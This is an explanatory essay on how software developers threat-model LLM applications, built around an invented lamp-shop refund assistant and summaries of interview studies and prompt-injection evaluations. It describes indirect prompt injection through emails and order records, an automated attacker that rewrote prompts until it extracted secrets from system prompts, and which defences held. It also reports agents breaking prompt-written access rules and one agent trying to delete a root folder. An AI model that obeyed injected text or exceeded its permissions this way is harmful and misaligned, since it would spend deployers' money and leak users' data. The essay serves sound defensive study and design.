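# How software developers perceive and model the risks of applications built on large language models

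## How an LLM application works and what a threat model is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation of it. An LLM application is a product in which conventional code calls an LLM while running and uses its output, such as a help desk that drafts its own replies or a search tool that answers in full sentences. Developers have to judge what could go wrong with these products, usually with habits they formed on conventional software. Their judgement matters because they rarely write checks for failures they haven't thought of.

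Take an invented case. An online shop sells lamps, and its one developer has built a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The shop is the assistant's *deployer*, meaning the organisation that puts an LLM application into service, whether or not it wrote the application. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, gives the word its own legal definition.)

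### From an email to a refund

A customer writes that her lamp arrived with a cracked shade and asks for her money back. The developer's code picks up the email, matches the sender's address to a customer account and fetches the shop's returns policy from a file. None of this involves AI. The code then puts together the model's input, which begins with the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions. The instructions are to answer politely, follow the returns policy, refund only damaged or missing goods and leave anything above £100 to staff. The code then adds the policy, the customer's account details and the email.

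The input also describes the *tools*, which are functions the model can ask the application to run. The refund assistant has two, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. (OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, has refunds for lost orders among its own examples.) For each tool the developer supplies a name, a description in plain English and a list of the values it needs, such as an order number. From there the exchange runs as follows:

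1. The code sends the whole input to the model.
2. The model returns a request to look up order 4417, the number the customer gave.
3. The code queries the order database, then calls the model again with everything from the first call plus the order record: one lamp, £38, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The model returns a request to refund £38 on order 4417.
5. The code passes that request to the shop's payment company, using the shop's own credentials, and the money moves.
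6. The code reports the successful refund to the model, which returns a reply for the customer, and the code emails it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces structured text that names a function and fills in the values, and the developer's program may then act on that text. The program repeats this loop as long as the model's responses contain tool requests. The refund assistant counts as an *agent* because the model chooses the steps and takes several of them with tools. An application that only summarised each email for a human clerk would not count as one.

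Only step 5, which runs in ordinary code, affects the shop's bank balance. The simplest version of that code copies the order number and amount from the model's request and passes them on. OpenAI recommends a strict mode that makes the request always match the developer's format, so the amount will be a number, but it may be the wrong one. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in values the code already knows. Its example is a refund function that gets the order number from the code instead of the model. OpenAI gives this advice to reduce the model's work, but it also has a security benefit, because if the code has already tied the email to order 4417, the model's output can't send the refund to a different order.

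### Instructions and data in one sequence

The developer's source code keeps the system prompt, the policy, the order record and the email under separate names, but the model receives them as one continuous sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with tags to mark who each part comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of a passage largely from how it sounds, whatever its tag. The tags can also be coarse. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return a tool's result in a message with the role "user", which is also the role for a person's own words, though the result goes in its own type of block.

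Conventional software can also end up running data as instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database cannot execute the text, whatever it contains. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs have no equivalent fix and may never get one, because a model only uses its input to predict the next token. The shop's rule about damaged goods and the customer's request for a refund both go into that prediction as text. Model makers train their models to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in the model enforces that priority.

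Researchers are still trying to make models distinguish instructions from data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training with special tags that label each passage as one or the other. The aim is for the model never to follow commands in text labelled as data, including tool results. David C's objection to earlier methods seems to apply here too: they add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. Such training can make the right behaviour more likely, but it can't guarantee it for every possible input, as a parameterised query does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers to assume that the boundary between instructions and data will eventually fail, and to restrict what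 the model may do and where its output can go.

### Failures with an attacker and without one

*Prompt injection* is text in the model's input that makes it depart from the developer's intentions. The injection is *direct* when a user types such text into the conversation, as a customer could if the shop also put the assistant behind a chat window. It is *indirect* when the text is in other material the model reads, such as an email to the refund assistant. An order record can also carry an injection if it includes a delivery note that somebody typed at the checkout months ago. A developer who thinks of the order database as the shop's own data may well overlook this.

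David C suggests that developers treat the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges uses for their own ends. The lamp shop's assistant can give orders to the shop's payment company, and anyone can write to the assistant, so a customer could use it to give orders they can't give directly.

How much damage follows depends on what the assistant can do. *Excessive agency* means having more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs, so that a wrong or manipulated output causes damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a list of risks that OWASP (2026) has since revised, treats these three separately. The refund assistant would have excessive functions if the developer had installed a ready-made database connector that could also delete orders. Its permissions would be excessive if the payment credentials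 worked for any sum on any order, and its autonomy would be excessive if a £2,000 refund went through without anyone checking it. David C sizes the risk by imagining that the attacker has been handed the tools directly and asking what the worst outcome would be.

OWASP's definition applies whatever causes the model to go wrong, and often there is no attacker. The model may confidently tell a customer that the shop accepts returns for ninety days when the policy gives thirty. Such an invention is called a hallucination or confabulation. It can do harm even if the model has no tools, because the customer may rely on it. The model may also take a mistaken action, such as refunding the wrong order when a customer has ordered the same lamp twice.

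Accidents and attacks differ in how often a developer should expect them, because accidents occur at some rate across ordinary emails, while an attacker looks for the one email that works and then sends it again. They also need different protection. A cap on refund size limits the loss in either case, but a filter for suspicious wording does nothing about the ninety-day answer.

The cap and the filter are both *guardrails*, which are checks on a model's input, output or actions, made by either fixed code or another model. The cap is fixed code that compares two numbers, so the wording of the email can't affect the comparison. A filter, whether it uses a second model or a list of forbidden phrases, has to judge text that the attacker wrote. David C therefore puts more weight on fixed code that limits what the system can do, and warns that attackers have endless ways to reword a message to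 get it past a block list.

Such checks belong at *trust boundaries*, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The refund assistant has an obvious one where email comes in from the internet. It has another between the model's output and the payment code, which is easier to miss because a tool request looks like a message from one part of the shop's software to another. But the request may reflect whatever the customer wrote, so developers have as much reason to distrust it as they have to distrust the email.

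### Threat modelling

A *threat model* is a structured account of what the developers want to protect, who or what could harm it, by which routes, and what they will do about each route. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, a training unit for security architects, organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. Microsoft wants teams to start before they write any code and to revisit the threat model whenever the design changes. For example, if the lamp shop's assistant had at first only answered questions, the team would have needed to revisit its threat model when the assistant gained the refund tool.

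Teams usually answer the question of what they are building by drawing a *data flow diagram*. These diagrams come in many styles, but all share four kinds of element (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025, *ThreMoLIA*). External entities are the people and outside systems that deal with the application, here the customer and the payment company. Processes are the software that transforms or routes data, such as the code that assembles the model's input and the code that carries out tool requests. Data stores hold information, here the order database, the policy file and the log. Data flows are the arrows between these elements. Analysts often add trust boundaries as dashed red lines across the arrows.

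If the shop rents the model from an outside company, the scheme lets the developer draw it either as an external entity or as one of the shop's own processes. Every arrow that leaves the model crosses a trust boundary if it is drawn as an external entity, whereas a model drawn as a process looks as dependable as the code next to it. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, diagrammed a real system similar to the refund assistant, which processes customers' emails and generates market reports. They drew the LLM components as processes. Even for this modest-sized product, the diagram had ten processes, seven data stores, two external entities and 27 data flows to inspect.

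To find out what can go wrong, the analyst takes the elements one at a time and works through a checklist. The usual one is STRIDE, an acronym of six categories of threat, which Microsoft was already using when Microsoft's *threat modeling again stride* (2007) appeared. Adam Shostack, who helped the company's product teams with threat modelling, recalled that they had once asked people simply to brainstorm, and that some structure made this work a lot better. Shostack's chart for the teams pairs each category with the security property it violates. For the refund assistant it might look like this:

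| Category | Property at stake | Example from the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone forges a real customer's address as the sender of an email |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder raises the price in an order record, so the refund exceeds the payment |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has no log to show otherwise |
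| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply to one customer contains another customer's home address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the shop's quota of model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An email leads the assistant to issue a £400 refund that only staff may approve |

STRIDE also links its categories to kinds of element, so an analyst looking at a data store, for instance, will think about information disclosure. The team then ranks the threats it has identified by likelihood and potential damage, and chooses a remedy for each.

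A vague entry is hard to act on. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* asks for the actor, the preconditions, what the actor does and the consequences. For the £400 refund, the actor is a customer with a genuine order, and the precondition is that the payment code carries out any request the model returns. The customer sends an email that makes the model ignore the limit in the system prompt, and the shop loses the money. With this much detail, the remedy is more or less clear. The shop can't stop customers from writing emails, but it can remove the precondition with a line of code that holds back any refund above £100.

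Whether anyone writes that entry depends on the analyst. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider STRIDE insufficient for the risks specific to generative AI. They note that even on conventional systems it takes expert knowledge, and that analysts who use it miss threats. Microsoft also warns that the checklist does not replace thinking like an attacker, which includes questioning the assumptions behind the design, such as the assumption that all authenticated users mean well.

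### The developer's mental model

Those assumptions come from a *mental model*, a person's picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Two developers with the same diagram of the refund assistant might have different mental models. One believes the £100 limit in the system prompt will always hold, like a rule in a program. This developer sees no route to a £400 refund, so they leave it out of the threat model and don't add a check to the payment code. The other believes the limit only makes large refunds less likely, so they add the check. Both have followed STRIDE correctly. Their products differ because STRIDE prompts developers to ask whether someone could exceed their authority, but the answer depends on what they believe about the language model.

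Even experienced security professionals can misunderstand prompt injection. David C reports that many who have a background in web applications think it is conceptually similar to SQL injection. This is an impression from conversations with colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. But someone who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query will look for a product or setting that fixes the vulnerability, and may stop worrying once they think they have found one.

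Vendors' documentation somewhat encourages old habits. Anthropic tells engineers that they can integrate tools like any other typed interface, meaning one that fixes the format of each request and reply, except that the caller is a language model choosing functions based on the conversation. A developer can get step 5 of the refund working by treating the tool as an ordinary interface. To see why step 5 needs a check, the developer also has to consider that a model chooses the function and that strangers write part of the conversation it bases that choice on.

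## Which risks developers name and which they put first

A threat model can only include risks that someone on the team thinks of. Researchers have mostly studied which risks developers think of by interviewing them about their own products. Developers of agents talk most about wrong answers and actions they can't trace, and less about attackers. Some of the habits behind these responses predate LLM applications.

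### Machine learning security before LLM applications

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies who used machine learning in fields such as healthcare, human resources and computer vision. The participants drew their systems on a shared digital whiteboard, from the incoming data to the finished product, and discussed what might threaten them. The interviewers then described attacks from the research literature and asked whether they could work against the participants' systems. In *evasion*, an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. In *membership inference*, the attacker works out from the model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data.

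Many participants began by describing one of these attacks but ended up describing ordinary computer security problems. One said that an evasion attacker would have to know "which keys we use", although the attack needs no cryptographic keys, only the chance to submit an input. Another took a "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python library, whereas in machine learning it means a pattern that an attacker has trained the model to react to. A third thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the poison could arrive in data that users upload. All three were thinking of a break-in, but these attacks don't require one, and neither does an attack by email on the lamp shop's refund assistant.

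Their defences followed the same pattern. Thirteen of the 15 described a defence, and all 13 named a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight named anything that would hinder an attack on the model itself, and they had often put it in place for other reasons. Three, for instance, had people in the loop but didn't think of them as a defence.

Seven participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four thought the problem belonged to someone else, such as the client or another team. One participant, whose product let people upload images, had seen few attempts to abuse it and concluded that poisoning was "not really a concern". Five participants didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked. Once the subject came up, six of the 15 felt insecure about it, including three of those five.

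Practitioners had one advantage over academic researchers, who tended to study a single model in isolation. Eleven participants described their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several models or pipelines. This wider view suits LLM applications, where the damage often happens in the code around the model, as when the refund assistant's payment code sends money. But it also made some participants vague, and one who was asked to specify a threat answered, "It's like everywhere."

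The seven doubters may have been right at the time. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023, that excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Asked what outsiders could access, 25.1% of respondents said they gave no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Another 32.8% let outsiders only submit inputs and see the results, and 7.7% made the model itself public. Earlier surveys had found low to medium concern about AI security, which Grosse and colleagues suggest may reflect a small attack surface. For example, a developer whose model sorted invoices inside one company could have had good reason to be unconcerned.

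That defence has a weakness because the survey could record only the access respondents knew about. Among those who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, about a tenth got more than three quarters of it from public sources, where outsiders could alter it before the company collected it. Similarly, the lamp shop's old delivery notes are in a private database, but customers wrote some of what is in it.

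LLM applications often give outsiders the access that many of those companies withheld. Anyone with an email account can send input to the refund assistant and read its answer. Developers who learned from earlier projects that nobody can access the model can no longer assume this.

### How Lee and colleagues questioned 35 developers

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from *The Perils of Agency* (June 2026), for which Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, all from different product teams. The developers' agents worked most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services such as those for a company's own staff.

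The researchers organised the study around a framework that one of them, Sauvik Das, had earlier devised with other colleagues to explain why people do or don't follow security advice. The framework covers *awareness* of a harm, *motivation* to act on it and *ability* to do so. The lamp shop's developer might lack any of the three. If they have never heard of indirect prompt injection, they lack awareness, and this is the only case in which a warning would help. If they know about it but put it off because a release is due on Friday, they lack motivation. If they want to stop it but can't find a method that works, they lack ability.

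Before the interview, each participant filled in a questionnaire. They picked the three principles that concerned them most for their product from a list of eight, which included accountability, fairness, and privacy protection and security. The researchers had taken risks from a published catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, and sorted them under the principles. Participants then rated how relevant each risk was to their product, but only for the three principles they had picked.

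The interview lasted about an hour and had a part for each element of the framework:

- For awareness, the interviewer took the participant's three principles in turn and asked when the team had last discussed a specific risk related to each.
- For motivation, the participant ranked five risks by importance and explained the order. The researchers had drawn the five at random from those the participant had rated as relevant.
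- For ability, the participant chose one risk the team had tried to reduce and drew a *bow-tie diagram*, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then added whatever the team had done about each cause and consequence.

In a bow-tie diagram for the refund assistant, the middle might read "refund on the wrong order". The left would show a cause, a customer's two identical orders, along with a check on which lamp arrived broken. The right would show the lost money, along with a cap on refunds to limit it.

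### The risks developers raised

Lee and colleagues sorted the developers' concerns into ten risks. The counts below are the number of developers, out of 35, who discussed each one.

| Risk | Developers | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 19 | One developer thought an IT agent that scored below 80% would harm the system it was supposed to help |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Clients in regulated fields wanted a record of every step |
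| Leaks of personal or proprietary information | 14 | An agent might pass customers' ID numbers to an outside tool |
| Attacks on connected resources, or damage to them | 10 | A cybersecurity team flagged an agent that was trying to find and delete the root folder |
| Policy violation | 8 | An agent might bypass the access rules its developers had given it |
| Behaviour that nobody can reproduce | 8 | An agent that wrote its own database searches was more flexible than keyword matching but less repeatable |
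| Unclear accountability | 8 | Several teams had built parts of one system, so it was hard to say who was responsible for a failure |
| Compounding errors | 7 | Every extra agent was another point of failure |
| Compounding delays | 4 | Each added tool or retrieval step could slow the response |
| Unauthorised use | 3 | In testing, an attacker could take over an agent and the machine it ran on |

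Developers worried that an agent's mistake in one step would become the input to the next, which can't happen with a single answer. If an agent needs ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. A team that tests each step separately could miss this high overall failure rate because each step would look reliable.

Users seem to share developers' concern about accuracy. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a large study of the problems people report with the main chatbots, found that basic performance failures were the most prominent, ahead of the subtler ethical issues that the technical literature often highlights. Commercial interest alone therefore can't explain developers' attention to accuracy, since wrong answers are also the failures that people see most.

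Eight of the 35 developers raised policy violation, the problem with the lamp shop's £100 limit. They had written their rules into the agent's prompt and knew that the agent might break them. As one put it, "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints." No entry in the AI Risk Atlas fully captured this risk, so these developers had identified it without the catalogue's help. The other 27 may have trusted their prompts, or they may have known about the risk and not mentioned it.

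It is harder to say how many developers were thinking about attackers. Of the ten who raised risks to connected resources, some worried about deliberate attacks and others about accidents. The agent that went looking for the root folder, for example, apparently did so without an attacker's involvement. The results don't count prompt injection separately, and the atlas puts injection attacks under "exploit trust mismatch" and manipulation of an agent's goal under "unauthorized use", so the counts don't show how many of the 35 developers had prompt injection in mind. One developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from it, and another feared that a "malicious prompt" would let someone tamper with the agent's tools.

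Developers also had little help in identifying risks. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or experts, and one of them had found "zero resources available". They relied on their own judgement and on what they knew from earlier AI systems, which could include the old assumption that outsiders can't access the model. Eight said they had to work out what agents could really do before deciding which risks deserved attention.

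### Job loss, fairness and privacy

Lee and colleagues found that developers seldom brought up harms beyond the product, such as job losses. The paper's appendix gives each participant's choice of three principles, and the totals are lopsided:

| Principle | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Performance and testing | 24 |
| Transparency and explainability | 20 |
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
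| Privacy protection and security | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Human-centred values | 2 |

Job loss belongs to the wellbeing principle, so only three developers could have had it among the risks they ranked. It came up for one of them, the developer of a customer support agent, who appears to have put it fourth out of five. (The appendix seems to list each developer's risks from first to last, since the order fits what several of them said about their rankings.)

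The low figure for fairness contrasts with what model developers write about their own work. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) cites an analysis of model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models. In that analysis, developers tended to report technical risks, including bias, while researchers wrote about governance and effects on society. Model developers may see bias as a property of their model, while application developers who pay to use the same model could easily see it as the supplier's responsibility. Neither study tested this explanation.

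Lee and colleagues say that developers give end-user privacy lower priority than product and business risks, yet 14 developers raised leaks of private or proprietary information. Such leaks also ranked far above any other risk. Sixteen developers included them among their five risks, and 13 of those 16 apparently put one first.

The two findings are consistent if "privacy" covers two kinds of loss. One is a leak, such as the refund assistant telling one customer another's address. Clients complain about leaks, and regulators fine companies for them. The other can occur even when an agent works as intended, because it needs access to people's messages, records and accounts to act for them. The lamp shop's assistant reads every email a customer sends, including one explaining that the lamp was for a hospital room. Nothing has leaked, so no one would file an incident report. The developers paid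 close attention to leaks and much less to this second kind of loss.

Lee and colleagues contrast their results with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, who named jobs and privacy among their main concerns about AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because the public answered a question about AI in general, while the developers answered one about what concerned them most *for their product*. A developer could worry a great deal about AI's effect on employment and still think that a tool for searching IT tickets has little to do with it.

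### What moved a risk up the ranking

Developers explained their rankings mostly in terms of consequences for the product, and many gave more than one reason. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task. Thirteen considered whether users would lose trust or find the product unusable, 12 considered how serious a failure would be in live use, and 11 considered whether it could lead to fines or legal trouble. Nine considered what clients or the business wanted at the time.

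These reasons often lead to sensible priorities, as they did for three developers who didn't have to choose between the business and the user. One, who developed an agent that answered questions about credit cards, said a hallucination there was no "silly mistake", because it could break regulations and cost users heavily. Another wanted traceable actions because the team couldn't fix a failure it couldn't reproduce. A third wanted users to see the risks so that they could decide which to take.

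Ranking risks by their effect on the company leaves out harms that don't affect it. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly refuses a customer a £38 refund, and she gives up. The shop keeps her money, and the failure doesn't show up in its accounts unless she complains. A mistaken refund does show up, so a developer who ranked risks this way would fix that first, though both come from the same error. Lost jobs are an extreme case, because the people who lose them may not use the product at all.

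Developers also considered how well they could deal with a risk. Fourteen gave a risk less weight if they trusted the model, tools or architecture involved, and 13 looked at the data protection they already had. Nine thought about how difficult a remedy would be. A risk ranked higher if its remedy was poorly understood and lower if the remedy was straightforward. Lee and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since teams might be expected to favour risks with a quick remedy. One developer gave priority to leaks of proprietary data because there were so many ways to make the agent leak, and "the way to mitigate that is not fully understood yet."

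This makes sense if developers rank risks by the danger they expect to remain after they have done what they can. For example, the lamp shop's developer might face two risks that would each cost about £5,000 a year if left alone. The first is refunds above £100, which the developer knows a line of code will stop. The second is replies that reveal another customer's details, for which the developer knows no dependable remedy. After a day's work, the expected cost of the first is close to zero and that of the second is still close to £5,000 a year. The second therefore seems more important, even though the developer would probably write the line of code first. The interviewers had asked about importance rather than the order of work.

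This reasoning works only if the developer is right about the remedy. One developer ranked *function-calling hallucination*, where the model requests the wrong function or fills in the wrong values, below other risks. The team was using ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and the developer said that their agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models." The low ranking is correct if that is true, but if the agents still hallucinate occasionally, the developer has ranked the risk lower even though it is not much smaller. This mistake is especially likely with prompt injection. A developer who expects a complete fix, like the one for SQL injection, will rank it lower, but no such fix exists, which is a good reason to rank it higher.

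The evidence for this finding is limited. Only nine developers considered how hard a risk would be to remedy, and the paper doesn't report how many of them raised a risk's priority for that reason and how many lowered it. It quotes only one person whose uncertainty raised a risk's priority.

### Why important risks stayed open

Developers had not always dealt with the risks they ranked highly. The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 of the 35 developers mentioned. Every check further complicated an already complicated system and needed maintenance as new attacks appeared. Twelve said that protection made the agent less useful or less accurate, ten that it competed with business priorities, nine that they were short of time, and six that the extra computation cost money. The developer who was concerned about leaks of proprietary data said that the team had "prioritized other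 functionalities first".

Fifteen developers described risks they didn't fully own, because another team had built the component or because they thought the matter lay outside their job. The developer of the credit card agent, who had called mistakes intolerable because of regulations, also said that regulation was "not really my concern". "I'm the tech guy," this developer explained, adding that anything beyond making the agent as reproducible as possible was up to the organisation. The developer may have seen the risk as serious and still expected somebody else to handle it. Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability. The team that owned the tool didn't consider fixing it a priority, so the developer's team had to find a way around it.

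Four of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study had passed on responsibility in much the same way, so the habit didn't begin with agents. It probably takes a different form in small companies. The lamp shop's only developer has no other team to wait for, but may assume that the model's supplier has dealt with prompt injection.

Some developers knew about the risks and wanted to address them, but struggled to do so. Ten had trouble assessing the risk. One, whose agent dealt with legal and compliance questions, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect." Another couldn't get enough test examples from a client. Thirteen said agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and the controls they did use often worked by restricting what the agent could do.

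### Security staff, with and without a list

Whereas Lee and colleagues gave their participants a list of principles from the start, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, first asked theirs to name problems. They interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Most of the participants use LLMs but don't build products with them, though a few of their teams had deployed LLM applications, such as an assistant that trains new employees. They are a useful comparison because thinking about attackers is their job.

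When participants sketched an ideal workflow that included an LLM and then argued against their own design, most of them stressed unreliable output. Many also complained that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at that hour look like data theft. About half blamed unreliable output on the information the model had received, not on the model.

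The interviewers waited until then to show them five risks with short definitions: hallucinations, bias, over-reliance, data leaks, and *model drift*, meaning that a model gets worse or no longer fits as conditions change. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of each. Over-reliance scored highest in almost all the interviews, since an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may let an attack through. At least one participant had described it before seeing the list, without using the term. This manager said analysts would skip a review because the model had been right so far, then skip another, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing.

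Bias was on Thurner and colleagues' list of risks, but it got little response, and many participants dismissed it. One head of security thought that a technical system couldn't be biased unless somebody had built the bias in. Many participants also raised risks that weren't on the list, including prompt injection and data poisoning. Thurner and colleagues had left out prompt injection because they wanted the list to cover consequences, not methods of attack. Members of red teams, who test defences by attacking them, were especially concerned about LLM tools with powerful permissions.

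A plausible explanation for the difference from the IBM developers is that security staff think first of attackers and developers think first of whether the product works, but the interviews differed too much to tell whether this is right. The security staff spent well over an hour discussing LLMs in security, with an interviewer from a security research group. The developers spent part of a shorter interview on principles they had chosen themselves, and 17 of the 35 hadn't chosen the one with "security" in its name.

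The security staff reasoned about data leaks much as the developers had. They rated the impact as high but saw the risk as manageable, because almost all of them thought an organisation could easily prevent leaks by running the model on its own servers. Yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services for LLMs at work.

### What silence about a risk means

Developers may know about risks they don't mention, and Lee and colleagues explicitly reject reading every omission in their results as ignorance. An IBM developer who never mentioned job losses may not have thought of them, or may have considered them a matter for management. The interviewer may also have been asking about something else, since the questions covered only the three principles the developer had picked. The lead author, who conducted all the interviews, was working at IBM Research at the time, so some developers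 may not have wanted to tell a colleague that their product could put people out of work.

The questions also focused on the product. Developers chose principles for their product, recalled discussions in their product team and ranked risks by importance "for this particular AI agent". The finding that they think mainly about risks close to the product is therefore partly a result of how the researchers asked. It still carries some weight, because wellbeing and fairness were among the options and hardly anyone picked them. But the same 35 people might have answered differently if asked, for example, "Who could this agent harm without your company ever finding out?"

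Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on reducing risks in an agent, at a company with an AI ethics board and its own governance tools. They think this group was probably more aware of risk than most. If so, developers elsewhere may name fewer risks, and the counts are weak evidence of how common each concern is across the industry. Some of the obstacles may also be less common at small companies, where fewer teams are involved and a problem is less likely to get lost between them.

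Other studies suggest that developers sometimes don't mention a risk because they haven't thought of it. In *Privy* (2025), 24 participants each used one of two versions of a tool for assessing the privacy risks of an AI product while it is still an idea. Those whose version included risk descriptions written by an LLM frequently used them to find risks they had overlooked. Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants likewise said that the structured exercise had helped them identify risks they hadn't considered. But Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that showing people well-known risks may have made those risks seem more important.

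Why a developer left out a risk may not matter much for the product. If the lamp shop's developer knows about indirect prompt injection but doesn't think of it while going through the data flow diagram, the threat model has the same gap as if they had never heard of it. A checklist entry might be enough to remind this developer, but someone new to the idea would also need to learn why a customer's email can change what the payment code does.

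## Why instructions, filters and passed tests guarantee less than developers expect

Developers who know that a customer's email can influence the payment code may still trust their defenses too much. They may assume that the model will always follow a rule in the system prompt, that prompt injection can be fixed as SQL injection was, and that a product that passed its tests will keep behaving the same way. Such assumptions work well for conventional software but not for language models.

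### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

In conventional code, a developer enforces a rule by writing it into the program. If every refund must go through the lamp shop's £100 check, no wording in an email can get a £400 refund past it.

The same £100 limit in the system prompt is only more text for the model to predict from. It probably makes the model much less likely to request a £400 refund, but nothing compares the two amounts.

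The developers Lee and colleagues interviewed typically wrote their agents' policies as prompts, including rules about users' permissions and what an agent could share with outside tools. Conventional software would enforce these rules in code. One developer recognized that such constraints "are not really constraints".

Instructions do help, though. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and planted hostile instructions in material the models would read while working. It recorded whether the attack worked and whether the model still finished its task in 41,824 attacked runs, some with defences and some without. Without a defence, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

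A comparison of defences used five models and a subset of attacks and tasks on which 58.2% of attacks succeeded. The best single defence, a set of firmer instructions, cut that to 14.3%. The prompt put the user's task in brackets, with an instruction to follow only what was inside them, and repeated that instruction after everything the model read.

That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but about one attack in seven still worked, and these attacks followed fixed templates. An attacker who knew about the brackets might have done better. The comparison is also a little rough, because four of the five models were tested with the firmer instructions on only seven of the ten tasks. Under attack, the firmer instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9. A developer would have to test the wording on their own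 model to learn how it affects task completion.

### An attacker who keeps rewriting

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested prompts against a more persistent attacker. They put three secret codes in a system prompt and built an LLM-powered program to extract them. The program made ten attempts per round, kept those that came closest and rewrote them for the next round. The attacker and the target both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

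After 25 rounds, most of the defences had leaked only a little. Deep and colleagues then let the program continue until it had extracted nearly everything or reached 500 rounds. A plain rule against revealing credentials lasted 49 rounds. Tags that marked the user's text as data lasted 84, a statement that the system prompt outranked the user lasted 247, and security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. The researchers appear to have run one long campaign against each defence, so luck may have affected the order.

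One defence, an output filter, never leaked when used alone. It used ordinary code to block any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks on the filter, alone and combined with the other defences, although six runs of 5,000 would total 30,000.

The result supports putting checks in code, but the test was easy. The filter was given the exact strings to block, and the scoring program also looked for exact strings, so a score of zero was close to guaranteed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss reworded and encoded leaks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

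The researchers also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their results was more favourable. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none scored above 0.10. A single secret was worth 0.30, so by their own measure no secret got out. Several imperfect layers together protected the secrets for 500 rounds, though the researchers reported only one such campaign.

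Fixed code works better for enforcing the lamp shop's refund cap than for filtering out the secret. A secret can take many forms in a reply, but the payment company accepts a refund only as a number, which the code can compare with the cap. Fixed code is less useful against the false promise of ninety-day returns, because the model could word that promise in many ways.

### Why the fix for SQL injection has no counterpart

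Developers who accept that prompts can fail may still expect a proper fix, since SQL injection has one. Suppose the shop's staff can search for orders by surname, and a carelessly written program builds the database command by joining three pieces of text: the start of the command up to an opening quotation mark, whatever the person typed, and a closing quotation mark. The database receives a single string and uses the quotation marks to find where the surname begins and ends. When someone searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. That only causes an error here, but an attacker can deliberately type text that the database will misread in the same way.

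A parameterised query avoids it in four steps:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname should go.
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do, which is to look in the orders table, compare the surname column with one value and return the matches.
3. The program sends "O'Brien" separately, as the value for the placeholder.
4. The database compares that value with the surnames it holds. It has finished parsing the command, so nothing in the value can change it.

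A developer could write a prompt in much the same way, as a template with a gap for the customer's email. But step 2 has no equivalent, because nothing fixes what the model will do before the email arrives. The model predicts its output from the completed prompt, including the email.

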